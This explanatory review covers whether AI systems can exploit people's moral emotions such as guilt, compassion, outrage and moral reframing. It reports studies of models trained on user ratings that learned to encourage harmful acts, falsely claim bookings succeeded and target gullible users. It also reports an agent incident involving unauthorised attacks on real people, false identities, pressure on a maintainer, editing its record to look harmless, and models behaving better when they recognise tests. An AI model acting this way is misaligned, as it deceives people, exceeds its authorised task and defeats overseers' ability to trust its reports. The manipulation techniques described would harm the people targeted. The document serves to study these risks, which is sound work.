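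Researchers can look for traces of this process inside a model. Each layer of a language model represents the words it processes as long lists of numbers. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, 4,000 short descriptions of situations, such as the death of a mother or a tornado passing through. Each description had one of ten emotion labels. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the model's internal numbers alone.

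On descriptions it had not been trained on, the best probe was right 63.6% of the time, against 10% for random guessing. A classifier that used only which words appeared in the text was right 54.6% of the time, so the model's internal numbers gave the probe some information about emotion that the words alone did not, but not much. Between pairs of emotions, a probe could distinguish lonely from furious 98.8% of the time, but afraid from terrified only 60.3% of the time, against 50% for random guessing.

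Bollepally and colleagues next had the model reply to 200 opening messages in the role of a medical assistant. They measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. Emotion-related words in the user's message got 1.89 times as much attention as the other words. But in 77% of cases, the internal representation of the reply was less closely aligned with the user's emotion than that of the message. The drop in alignment was largest for anger and fury. The experiment can't show whether the model was responding calmly to angry people, as a good listener would, or whether its training had pushed it towards cheerful language whatever the user felt.

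It also leaves open whether the representations of emotion shaped the replies. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and high attention to a word doesn't prove that the word changed the reply. A better test would alter the representation directly, for example by making it less like sadness and more like anger, and check whether the reply changed to match. Bollepally and colleagues suggest such experiments as a next step.

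The researchers use "affective empathy" to mean producing an appropriate response, which doesn't require sharing a feeling. In more usual terms, they studied a possible basis for cognitive empathy and what the model did afterwards. The ten emotions they studied included anger and gratitude but not guilt or compassion. They also looked for emotions in situations that people had already described, whereas a manipulator has to predict how its own message will make someone feel.

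### Where the comparison with psychopathy fails

Fabes and colleagues see one important difference between a person with psychopathy and a system that understands feelings without sharing them, despite the apparent similarity. A person with psychopathy has an emotional system that responds weakly to other people's distress, while a language model, in their view, has no such system. They use Blair's findings only to show that one can study what a system does with people's feelings separately from what it feels.

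Parents often teach children not to hurt others by pointing out the victim's distress. Blair cites a study in which this and other positive kinds of parenting made antisocial behaviour less likely in healthy children but had no significant effect on children with psychopathic tendencies. Blair thinks such children are hard to socialise because other people's fear and sadness don't bother them. Developers of language models can directly reward some replies and penalise others, so a lack of feeling need not make a model hard to train.

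Psychopathic people and language models also differ in motive. Psychopathy involves self-centredness as well as weak emotional responses, and Blair notes that psychopathic people are more aggressive in pursuing their goals. Lacking feelings doesn't by itself make a language model want money or status. If it exploits people, the reason must come from something else, such as its training or the instructions of the company that runs it.

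Users can infer little about a machine even from a cold manner, which might give a callous person away. Fabes and colleagues list five habits that make people feel understood: naming their emotion, rephrasing what they said, telling them their reaction makes sense, remembering earlier details and matching their way of speaking. A developer can switch most of these off with written instructions, and users will then find the system cold. But Fabes and colleagues argue that the model can still detect emotions. A blunt chatbot may therefore read a user's feelings as well as a warm one does.

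### Indifferent by default, or trained to care

Fabes and colleagues hold that nobody on the other side of the conversation cares about the user. A model computes each reply afresh from the text it receives, and talking to someone normally doesn't change its weights (the numbers that developers set during training). The chat history and any stored notes do change, but a user or company can edit or delete them. Users notice that an AI companion has adapted to them and conclude that the relationship has changed the model itself, as it would change a person.

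This is a good argument against treating adaptation as evidence of care, but a less convincing one that a model can't give any weight to a user's welfare. A doctor in an emergency department may do everything possible for a stranger, forget the case within a week and be no different afterwards. Concern doesn't have to grow out of a relationship. Fabes and colleagues say that a model's standing tendencies come from its training and are fixed in its weights. Those tendencies could include protecting users.

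The opposing view is that such a tendency would be a functional kind of concern, because a reply's effect on the user would influence the system's choice in its own right. Suppose a developer rewards honest warnings, including ones users dislike, and the finished model keeps telling someone that their diet is dangerous even though they get annoyed and might stop using the app. It seems wrong to call that system indifferent to the user's welfare just because it feels nothing.

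One could object that concern without feeling is only an imitation. The dark empaths reported sharing people's emotions and still used guilt against them more than most, which shows that feeling isn't enough for concern. It doesn't show that concern is possible without feeling, and people who disagree about this may mean different things by "concern". A user's safety depends more on how reliably the AI protects them than on whether its concern counts as real.

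Human raters can reward only what they notice, and they may prefer replies that aren't good for the user. Fabes and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues of five widely used AI assistants trained with human feedback. In that study, raters and the models trained to imitate their judgements sometimes favoured well-written replies that confirmed a user's beliefs over accurate ones. An assistant trained this way may learn to give weight to approval instead of the user's welfare.

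A finished model's leanings depend on its post-training, and developers can try to make them ethical, which complicates the idea that models are indifferent by default. To tell a model that gives weight to people's welfare from one that only seeks their approval, researchers would need cases where raters would mark down the reply that is best for the user, or where a harmful reply would please everyone who read it.

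## How goals and training can turn feelings into means

A caring system and an indifferent one choose differently when the most effective message would hurt someone. A simple rule makes the difference precise. The system gives each possible message a score and sends the one with the highest:

score = (chance of compliance × value of compliance) − w × (expected harm to the person)

Compliance means the person does what the system is trying to get them to do, such as buying something or staying in a chat. Its value is how much that helps the system's goal, and w is the weight the system gives to the person's welfare. For an indifferent system w is 0, and for a malicious one it is negative. The rule can describe which replies a language model tends to choose even if the model doesn't calculate anything like this.

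### A worked example

In this invented example, each person's compliance is worth 10 to a system that can send either an honest message or a guilt appeal. The honest message succeeds with 20% of people. The guilt appeal succeeds with 50% of the half who are guilt-prone and 10% of the rest. It also harms each guilt-prone person by 6 on the same scale, whether or not they comply. The table shows what these numbers imply for an indifferent system.

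| What the system sends | People who comply | Average score when w = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest message to everyone | 20% | 2 |
| Guilt appeal to everyone | 30% | 3 |
| Guilt appeal to guilt-prone people, honest message to the rest | 35% | 3.5 |

If the system can't tell people apart, it uses guilt on everyone, because 30% is better than 20%. If it can recognise guilt-prone people, it uses guilt only on them and gains another five percentage points, which is the benefit of modelling people's emotions. Guilt-prone people suffer equally under both policies, but under the second one everyone else sees only honest messages, so anyone who tested the system on people who aren't guilt-prone would find nothing wrong.

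If the system gives welfare a weight of w, the honest message to a guilt-prone person scores 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the guilt appeal scores 0.5 × 10 − 6w, or 5 − 6w. The scores are equal when w is 0.5, and the honest message scores higher when w is above that. When w is 1, the guilt appeal scores −1, which is worse than sending nothing.

A system that couldn't tell people apart would switch to honesty at a lower value of w. Using guilt on everyone scores 3 − 3w on average, which falls below honesty's score of 2 once w exceeds one third. In this example, then, a system that is better at spotting guilt-prone people needs more concern for their welfare to keep it honest.

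Concern for welfare also has limits under this rule. If the guilt appeal did people no harm, the system would choose it over the honest message for guilt-prone people at any w, even if it was a lie. w matters only when the system expects harm, so a system that wrongly expects none will behave like an indifferent one.

A system could come to choose messages that use people's feelings as a means because an operator gives it a covert goal, because its training rewards approval or engagement, or because it finds that influencing someone helps with a task.

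### A covert goal from an operator

Companies that build products on a language model, called operators, usually give the model written instructions that users don't see. A shop could tell its assistant to push whatever earns the most profit, and a companion app could tell its characters to keep people talking. A model that is good at predicting feelings may identify guilt as an effective way to follow such instructions, even if they don't mention it.

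A model whose post-training strongly inclined it to protect users might refuse a covert goal, or pursue it only by honest means. Researchers have tested covert goals in experiments, but a company without research skills can give a model one by writing a few sentences of instructions.

An ordinary user can also set the goal, with someone else as the target. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. In one group of conversations, users kept asking what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote the messages word for word, told them how many hours to wait before replying and suggested what the researchers call "psychological manipulation tactics". Many users seem to have sent the messages with little or no change.

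The people who received those messages had no say in how Claude behaved. If developers train a model on users' ratings, a user who gets the reply they hoped for may rate the advice highly, but the person who sent that reply never rates anything. A model could therefore learn to treat its users well while disregarding the people they want to influence.

### Training that rewards approval or engagement

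A system can also learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to, if manipulation helps produce what its training rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained it to write more replies like those that earned a thumbs up, then repeated the process.

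They did this in four settings, and the model learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style chats, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and gave good ratings to replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage them.
- A booking assistant faced a booking tool that failed, and users disliked hearing about the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to raise doubts about whether the trip was a good idea.
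- Some users were unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking. If they went ahead they enjoyed it, and this could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers.
- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme they were.

Not all real people in distress would reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a smaller share of users who did. They gave these users backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them and encourage harmful behaviour in them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

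This resembles the last row of the table above, except that the model learned whom to target from ratings alone. For everyone except the 2%, giving good advice was also the way to get good ratings, so the model's good advice to them is not evidence that it cared about them.

Williams and colleagues then tried two ways to prevent the harm. Adding standard safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to improve the therapy chats. It did raise the model's scores on safety tests, which could make developers think they had solved the problem. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. But in the booking setting, the assistant stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. The trained models often showed nothing unusual on public tests for flattery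 and toxic language, and the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored the same as before training.

The researchers also had a version of the model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. A model's statements about someone's welfare can therefore be a poor guide to whether that welfare affects its choices.

The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers accept that some of its settings were unrealistic. The model also learned mainly encouragement, omission and lying, rather than appeals to guilt or compassion. But this kind of training reinforces whatever earns good ratings, so it would probably have taught the model to appeal to guilt if doing so had earned them.

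About five months later, a milder version of the problem appeared in a real product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT, completed on 25 April 2025, that made it noticeably more eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, nobody can say how much the ratings alone contributed.

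Training on sales, votes or engagement can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text, and the researchers trained the models on the versions that most preferred. Misleading or harmful content became more common in nine out of ten cases, even though the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful.

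The increases were often small in absolute terms. One model misrepresented products in 2.28% of its sales pitches before training and in 2.60% afterwards. Disinformation in the other model's social media posts had the largest relative increase, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The campaign messages come closest to using moral emotions, since they included inflammatory lines such as "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution". One model used populist rhetoric in 26.7% of its messages before training and in about 30% afterwards.

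Real users' approval doesn't reliably track their welfare either. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort what a user believed, valued or did. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, which risked giving users false beliefs, made up 0.076% of conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. A developer who trained a model on these ratings could therefore make such conversations more common. This doesn't prove that the users came to harm, and some may have wanted the AI to decide for them.

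### An agent that needs someone's cooperation

A person may be an obstacle to an AI agent even when the agent's task has nothing to do with people. The clearest example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026, AISI gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The agents could access the real internet, and AISI had switched off some of the usual safety filters to see what the models could do.

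UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations, which occurred in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person responsible for approving it, who refused. AISI found no evidence that the incident had caused real-world harm.

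Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of pursuing the task. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to complete without going beyond what AISI had intended. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. The incident is evidence that an agent may try to influence people because doing so helps with a task. It is weaker evidence about moral emotions, since AISI describes social pressure and false identities but doesn't single out guilt or compassion.

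The agent had also described the people it targeted as simulated characters in the exercise. If it really expected no harm, it could have given some weight to people's welfare and still gone ahead. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulation. An agent on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise.

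After about four edits, when asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. For three of the six, the gap between their answers and their actions was clear only with some wordings of the question.

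This looks like a weight on welfare (w) of 0, because evidence of harm changed what the models said but often didn't change what they did. But Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 also engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion would let it carry on. For example, it inferred that the target was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Such reasoning lowers the harm an agent expects, so even an agent that gave some weight to welfare might go ahead.

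The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in between 0% and 8%. Not every attack involved putting pressure on a person. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the responses it was getting were fake.

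The models' reasons for stopping may be more revealing. When Mythos 5 didn't complete an attack, it mainly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning. Under the choice rule, such obstacles mean a low chance of success, so the model might try again when the attack is easier. Several others, including Anthropic's later Opus 5, mainly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. Newer Anthropic models attacked rarely or never, but they were also much better at recognising when someone was testing them, so it is uncertain whether they would behave as well outside tests.

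### Why an indifferent system might still be honest

People may stop trusting a system that manipulates them. The choice rule scores one message at a time, but most businesses want their customers to come back. Suppose a guilt-prone customer's future purchases are worth another 10 to the system. When w is 0, the guilt appeal scores 3 points more than the honest message. So if the guilt appeal drives away more than 30% of these customers, and the honest message drives away none, even an indifferent system does better by being honest.

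Some evidence suggests that people object to this kind of influence when they notice it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes chatbot users, many of whom believed that companies deliberately made chatbots flatter them to keep them engaged. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback on its update and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

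But losing trust restrains a system only if the loss affects what the system is pursuing. Williams and colleagues trained their model on conversations with only one or two exchanges, so a user's regret a week later would have had no effect on its reward. People may also like being flattered. Before OpenAI released its update, the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt it was slightly off. The company relied on the users' reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

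Others may notice the manipulation and stay anyway. One user in the study of flattery wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." If a system manipulates only 2% of its users, losing some of them may barely change its average results.

Reputation is an even weaker restraint on an agent that deals with strangers and can change its name. When someone publicly challenged the agent in the AISI incident, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A company can't escape its reputation so easily, but its agent might contact people who never learn which company it works for.

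Honest messages may also persuade more people. If the honest message in the worked example persuaded 60% of guilt-prone people, it would beat the guilt appeal even when w was 0. El and Zou's results give this argument some support. In 925 comparisons, real people chose the trained model's product descriptions over the original model's 56.2% of the time. If misrepresentation was as rare as the researchers measured, it would account for only about 1.3 of the 6.2 percentage points above an even split, even if every misleading description had won. One of the models also wrote more popular social media posts after training, while its disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% with one training method.

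Even so, honesty can work best on average without working best on every person. Suppose that only a fifth of people in the worked example were guilt-prone. Using guilt on everyone would then succeed 18% of the time, compared with 20% for honesty. But a system that used guilt only on guilt-prone people, and honesty on everyone else, would succeed 26% of the time. A study that compared only the average effects of the two messages would show that honesty works better overall, but not that guilt works better on some people.

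Honesty also fails when the facts give a person no reason to do what would serve the system's goal. The booking assistant could say nothing true that would please a user whose booking had failed. The coding agent had no honest argument for letting malicious code into a public project, so it could get the code approved only through deception or pressure.

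## Which moral intuitions can be exploited

An AI system that does not care about people has a reason to use their moral feelings only if those feelings respond predictably to words. Psychologists have studied five cues that might produce such responses. The table lists each cue, the feeling or judgement it should trigger, and the action that should follow.

| Lever | Cue | Feeling or judgement | Action | Human evidence |
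|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Someone is suffering, and the reader ought to help | "I have done wrong" | Making amends | Fair for feelings, weak for behaviour |
| Compassion for one victim | A name, a photograph and a story | Sympathy | Giving money | Weak |
| Outrage | Words that condemn a wrongdoer | Anger | Sharing the message, punishing the offender | Fair for sharing, weak on what causes it |
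| Moral reframing | An argument based on the audience's own values | "This is right after all" | Supporting a policy or candidate | Mixed |
| Moral disengagement | An excuse for doing harm | Less guilt | Doing what one would otherwise have thought wrong | Weak on whether other people's excuses cause it |

Moral appeals generally have small effects. In *Forced to Face the Truth*, Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues (2026) estimated an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations from more than 400 studies. With an effect that size, a person who saw the appeal would score higher than a person who didn't about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the appeal did nothing. In 12% of the studies, the appeal significantly backfired. Information about the consequences of an action worked particularly well, while telling people what others think they should do was more likely to backfire.

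Another meta-analysis, described in the University of Groningen's *Moral appeals have a behavioral impact, especially when combined with social norms* (2026), also found a small positive effect on behaviour. It found no condition in which the effect was negative, though pushy language weakened the appeals. This is compatible with the 12% figure, because appeals can backfire in individual studies even if every type works on average.

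Even these small averages may be too high. A review led by René Bekkers at VU Amsterdam found that repeat studies consistently produced weaker results than the originals, and that reminding people of their values didn't reliably make them give more (reported in Lake, 2026, *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*).

### Guilt and the wish to make amends

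A guilt appeal describes someone's suffering and suggests that the reader caused it or has a duty to help. The persuader can then offer a way to make amends, such as a donation or a purchase.

*When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies (7,512 participants) that compared guilt appeals with neutral controls. The average effect across all outcomes was 0.19 standard deviations. The appeals had a larger effect on how guilty people felt (0.46) than on what they intended to do (0.29) or actually did (0.16). This gap makes sense because people can relieve guilt by rejecting the message instead of acting on it.

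Guilt appeals that blamed the reader had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for those that only described the suffering. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may accept that they caused a harm and still find a justification for it. People also tend to resist messages that seem to limit their freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) reports meta-analyses in which the angrier a message made people, the less it persuaded them (r = −0.23).

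Appeals seemed to work better when they recommended a way to make amends. Those that did had an average effect of 0.22, compared with −0.20 for those that didn't, though only three studies tested appeals without such a recommendation. When Peng and colleagues analysed these features together, the difference for amends was no longer significant and the difference for blame was only marginally significant.

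There are also reasons to doubt the overall average. The four unpublished studies had an average effect of 0.01, compared with 0.22 for the published ones, although formal tests found no sign of publication bias. Most of the studies measured the effect straight away, and the only one that measured it more than a week later found roughly none (−0.03).

Older meta-analyses found larger effects, with correlations of 0.28 and 0.26, but they covered people who had actually done something wrong and then received a request. Peng and colleagues note that such people may comply for reasons other than guilt. A persuader who can use only words can't rely on getting effects that large.

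Unlike a poster or a letter, an AI system could induce guilt through conversation. In the meta-analysis, asking people to recall or imagine something that made them feel guilty had a larger average effect (0.35) than persuasive messages (0.19). A chatbot could ask about such a memory, or bring one up from an earlier chat, and then suggest an easy way to make amends without blaming the user. It is unclear how much these advantages would matter in practice. The chatbot could also present itself as the victim, as in Jessie's plea.

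### Compassion for one identified victim

Many fundraisers believe that an appeal with one child's name and photo raises more money than statistics about thousands of children. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. The usual explanation is that people give out of sympathy, and they feel little of it when they read statistics.

The best-known evidence comes from *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006). In its first study, 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania earned $5 for filling in an unrelated survey, then received a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture and short description of a little girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read facts about starvation in Africa gave $1.17.

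Even in this study, the evidence that sympathy caused the difference was incomplete. People who saw the girl didn't report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the facts, but their feelings were more strongly correlated with their donations (r = 0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39).

The researchers also gave half of the participants a short lesson about the effect before they read the letter. The lesson cut donations for the girl to $1.36 and left donations in response to the statistics almost unchanged, at $1.26. Thinking about the inconsistency seems to have made people less generous to the girl without making them more generous to anyone else.

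Later attempts to reproduce the basic effect have mostly failed. Maier and colleagues found no support for it, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's register of replications. They estimated that the effect explained none of the variation in the outcome, with an upper bound of 0.3%. An earlier meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley of 41 effects from 22 experiments had found a weak correlation of 0.05. This fell to 0.002 when Maier and colleagues reanalysed those studies and allowed for publication bias. The experiments in *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals for one victim and appeals for many.

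An appeal can also make people more emotional without making them more generous. In several experiments in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, a picture of a child affected people's emotions but not how much they were willing to donate. In one of these experiments, people were less willing to donate after reading a personal letter from parents to their child with cancer than after reading about a hospital's work.

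In the same experiments, a technique called unit asking did raise the amount people were willing to give. The fundraiser first asks how much someone would give to help one child, then how much they would give to help the whole group. Unit asking had no detectable effect on emotions, so someone who only wanted money might raise more by asking about one child first than by using a sadder photograph.

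AI systems can easily invent victims, with a face and a life story for each reader, but this would gain little if identified victims don't increase donations. They may still increase donations from some people and not from others. Czech (2026), in a note for fundraisers, describes research in which abstract appeals to principle could work better than concrete stories for donors who put little value on loyalty. A system that could identify these donors could exploit this, but only if the difference between them and other donors replicates, and many findings about fundraising have not replicated.

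### Outrage and moral-emotional language

Outrage usually begins with a message that describes a wrong and condemns whoever did it. Angry readers then pass the message on or demand punishment. Small and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people punished an identified wrongdoer more than an unidentified one, and their greater anger at the identified wrongdoer helped explain the difference.

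Most research on online outrage looks at what people share. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues counted the moral-emotional words in hundreds of thousands of tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20% more retweets, a pattern they called moral contagion. Their word list included "kill" and "protest" but also "compassion", so the result isn't only about outrage.

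Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, used the original data to reproduce the finding that moral-emotional words predict more sharing, then tested it on six other collections of tweets. Before they controlled for other features of the tweets, the words predicted more sharing in only two of the six, one about COVID-19 and one about the Mueller report. In the other four, the words predicted less sharing or had no significant association with it.

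They then tested a deliberately absurd theory, that people share tweets because they contain the letters X, Y and Z. The number of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In five of the six, it predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words, taken alone. A meaningless feature could therefore pass some of the same tests as moral language.

*Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), by members of the original team, answers part of this criticism. They repeated the analysis with 849,266 new observations. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories and found that each moral-emotional word was associated with 12% more sharing. These results make it hard to dismiss the pattern as a fluke of three topics. But more data of the same kind can't show that the words cause the sharing,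 because people may use such words mostly about events that others would have shared anyway.

The size of the effect also depends on how researchers measure moral language. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* (2025, work in progress), Cheng, Rice and colleagues used a language model instead of a word list. Moral language predicted more retweets in seven of nine collections, including more than three times as many for tweets about COVID-19. But the model matched human judgements of whether a tweet was moral 72% of the time, only slightly more often than word lists (68% to 70%). It would be surprising if this small improvement in measurement had revealed so large an effect.

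How far moral-emotional language spreads also depends on the topic and on who posts it. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, reports that such language spread widely when people blamed individuals. The effect was weaker, and sometimes reversed, on questions of how institutions work. Ordinary accounts gained more from emotional language than verified and institutional ones.

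This last finding could matter for AI because an operator can run many ordinary accounts. A system could write thousands of accusations, see which ones spread and write more like them, without considering whether they were fair. Training of this general kind slightly increased the populist rhetoric in El and Zou's campaign messages, although their voters were simulated. But a post can spread among people who already agree with it, so share counts are weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

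### Moral reframing

Moral reframing means arguing for a position using moral values the audience already holds. An environmentalist might tell conservatives that protecting nature is patriotic. If the argument works, the conservatives come to see protecting nature as right by their own standards and support it.

The idea draws on moral foundations theory, which Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004. The theory holds that people have several kinds of partly innate moral intuition, which each culture develops differently. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a summary of the five original foundations, and this table shortens it.

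| Foundation | What first triggered it | What triggers it now | Typical emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | One's own child suffering or in need | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion, anger at the perpetrator |
| Fairness | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt |
| Loyalty | Threats to the group | Sports teams, nations | Group pride, rage at traitors |
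| Authority | Signs of high and low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear |
| Purity (or sanctity) | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sex that people consider deviant | Disgust |

Modern triggers also show that moral feelings respond to appearances. People can pity a cartoon character even though it can't suffer, and resent a broken vending machine even though it isn't trying to cheat anyone.

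Studies in many cultures support the general division of moral intuitions into five kinds. A Swedish study found that this division fitted people's answers imperfectly, but better than simpler alternatives. In the United States, liberals tend to emphasise care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. People on each side may therefore fail to persuade the other because they argue from values that the other side cares less about.

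Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, review experiments that framed political messages to fit the audience's moral values. In 2013, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer wrote an environmental message that appealed to purity by describing pollution as contamination. After reading it, conservatives were about as favourable to environmental protection as liberals. In other studies, reframed videos weakened conservatives' opposition to masks for at least a week, and criticism that matched voters' values reduced their support for a candidate. In a field experiment, campaigners increased support for abortion rights by tailoring conversations to the values each person expressed.

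Other experiments found little or no persuasive effect from moral framing. *Examining Intended and Unintended Effects of Morally Framed Climate Messages* (2024) tested five moral frames on 715 American adults. Matching the frame to a person's values didn't increase support for climate policies, though people rated mismatched messages as less effective. In *Putting morality to work*, a dissertation about COVID-19 boosters and sex education, reframed messages sometimes made conservative Christians angrier and more inclined to argue back.

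It is also unclear who responds to moral frames. In one study that Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla review, reframing worked only when it appealed to traditionally conservative values. But PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which only liberals reacted to the moral frame. They were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights if it referred to family, social order and purity.

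Feinberg and Willer suggest that some failures are due to poorly designed messages, which didn't stir the right emotion or sounded wrong to the audience. This is plausible, but it could explain away any failure unless researchers can identify a good message before they test it. Much more research has tested matching messages to people's goals, needs or values in general. Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022) combined 702 such experiments and found a correlation of about 0.20 between matching and persuasion. Because these experiments cover many kinds of motive, they are only indirect evidence for moral reframing.

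People rarely use moral reframing without prompting. When Feinberg and Willer asked participants to write a message that would persuade their political opponents, fewer than 10% appealed to the opponents' values. But when Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla asked 249 American liberals to choose between two ready-made environmental messages for a conservative audience, 73% chose the reframed one, mostly because they thought it would work. Those who rejected it wanted to stay true to their own beliefs.

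An operator could remove both obstacles by telling an AI system to reframe its arguments. An indifferent system would have no values to betray, although a model trained to be honest might refuse to pretend to hold a value. Like the campaigners in the abortion experiment, a chatbot could work out what people care about from what they say, but it could talk to far more people. Moral reframing may therefore be the technique that benefits most from automation, even though its average effect is uncertain.

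### Moral disengagement

A guilt appeal makes guilt stronger, but a persuader may want to make it weaker. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways in which people switch off the self-criticism that normally stops them from doing what they think is wrong. He described eight. Suppose an engineer is wondering whether to hide a safety fault. Someone who wanted the fault hidden could offer excuses of each kind:

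- The act isn't really bad, because it protects people's jobs (moral justification), is only "tidying up the report" (euphemism), or is nothing compared with what other firms do (advantageous comparison).
- The engineer isn't responsible, because a manager made the decision (displacement) or the whole team signed it off (diffusion).
- Nobody will get hurt (distortion of the consequences).
- The customers don't deserve concern, because they are idiots (dehumanisation) or should have read the manual (blaming the victim).

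The engineer should then feel less guilty about hiding the fault and be more likely to do it.

In the experiment that comes closest to testing this, Bandura and two colleagues (1975) asked students to punish groups' poor decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. Students who overheard a degrading description of a group gave it stronger shocks than those who overheard a favourable one. Students also gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility with others. The study suggests that a few words from someone else can make people crueller, but it was small and is half a century old.

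Most later research is correlational. In a 2014 meta-analysis by Gini, Pozzoli and Hymel, children and teenagers who accepted more of these excuses were also more aggressive (r = 0.28). This may be because excuses lead to aggression, because aggressive children make excuses afterwards, or both. The evidence that people who do wrong have excuses is much stronger than the evidence that a persuader can get someone to do wrong by supplying excuses.

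An AI system could supply a fitting excuse just when a person hesitates. Training on users' ratings might reinforce this, since a model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to encourage users who wanted to steal or take drugs. The system can also be the excuse, because a person who follows its advice can say the decision wasn't really theirs.

AI agents can produce similar reasoning about their own actions. Mythos 5's argument that its target was only another AI resembles what Bandura described in people who deny that their victim matters. The resemblance doesn't show that the model had any guilt to reduce.

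### Moral language in generated text

In an early analysis, Carlos Carrasco-Farré (2024) compared arguments written by language models and by people. The models used moral words more often, both positive and negative, but their arguments were no more emotional overall. He concluded that moral language might be one way models persuade, though a difference in word use can't show that the moral words changed anyone's mind.

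In *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues, 2025), three models wrote 134,136 attacks on press releases from American government agencies, most of them concerned with defence. The researchers asked for each of 23 techniques, such as appeals to fear, name-calling and flag-waving, in both a press statement and a social media post. They counted words associated with the five moral foundations.

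Of the moral words that GPT-4 used, 32% on average were about care, 26% about authority and 26% about loyalty. Only 12% were about fairness and 4% about purity. Gemma 2, a small model from Google, also used words about care most, while Meta's Llama 3.1 used words about loyalty most. The proportions also varied with the technique. When GPT-4 appealed to authority, 42% of its moral words were about authority, and when it used flag-waving, 38% were about care.

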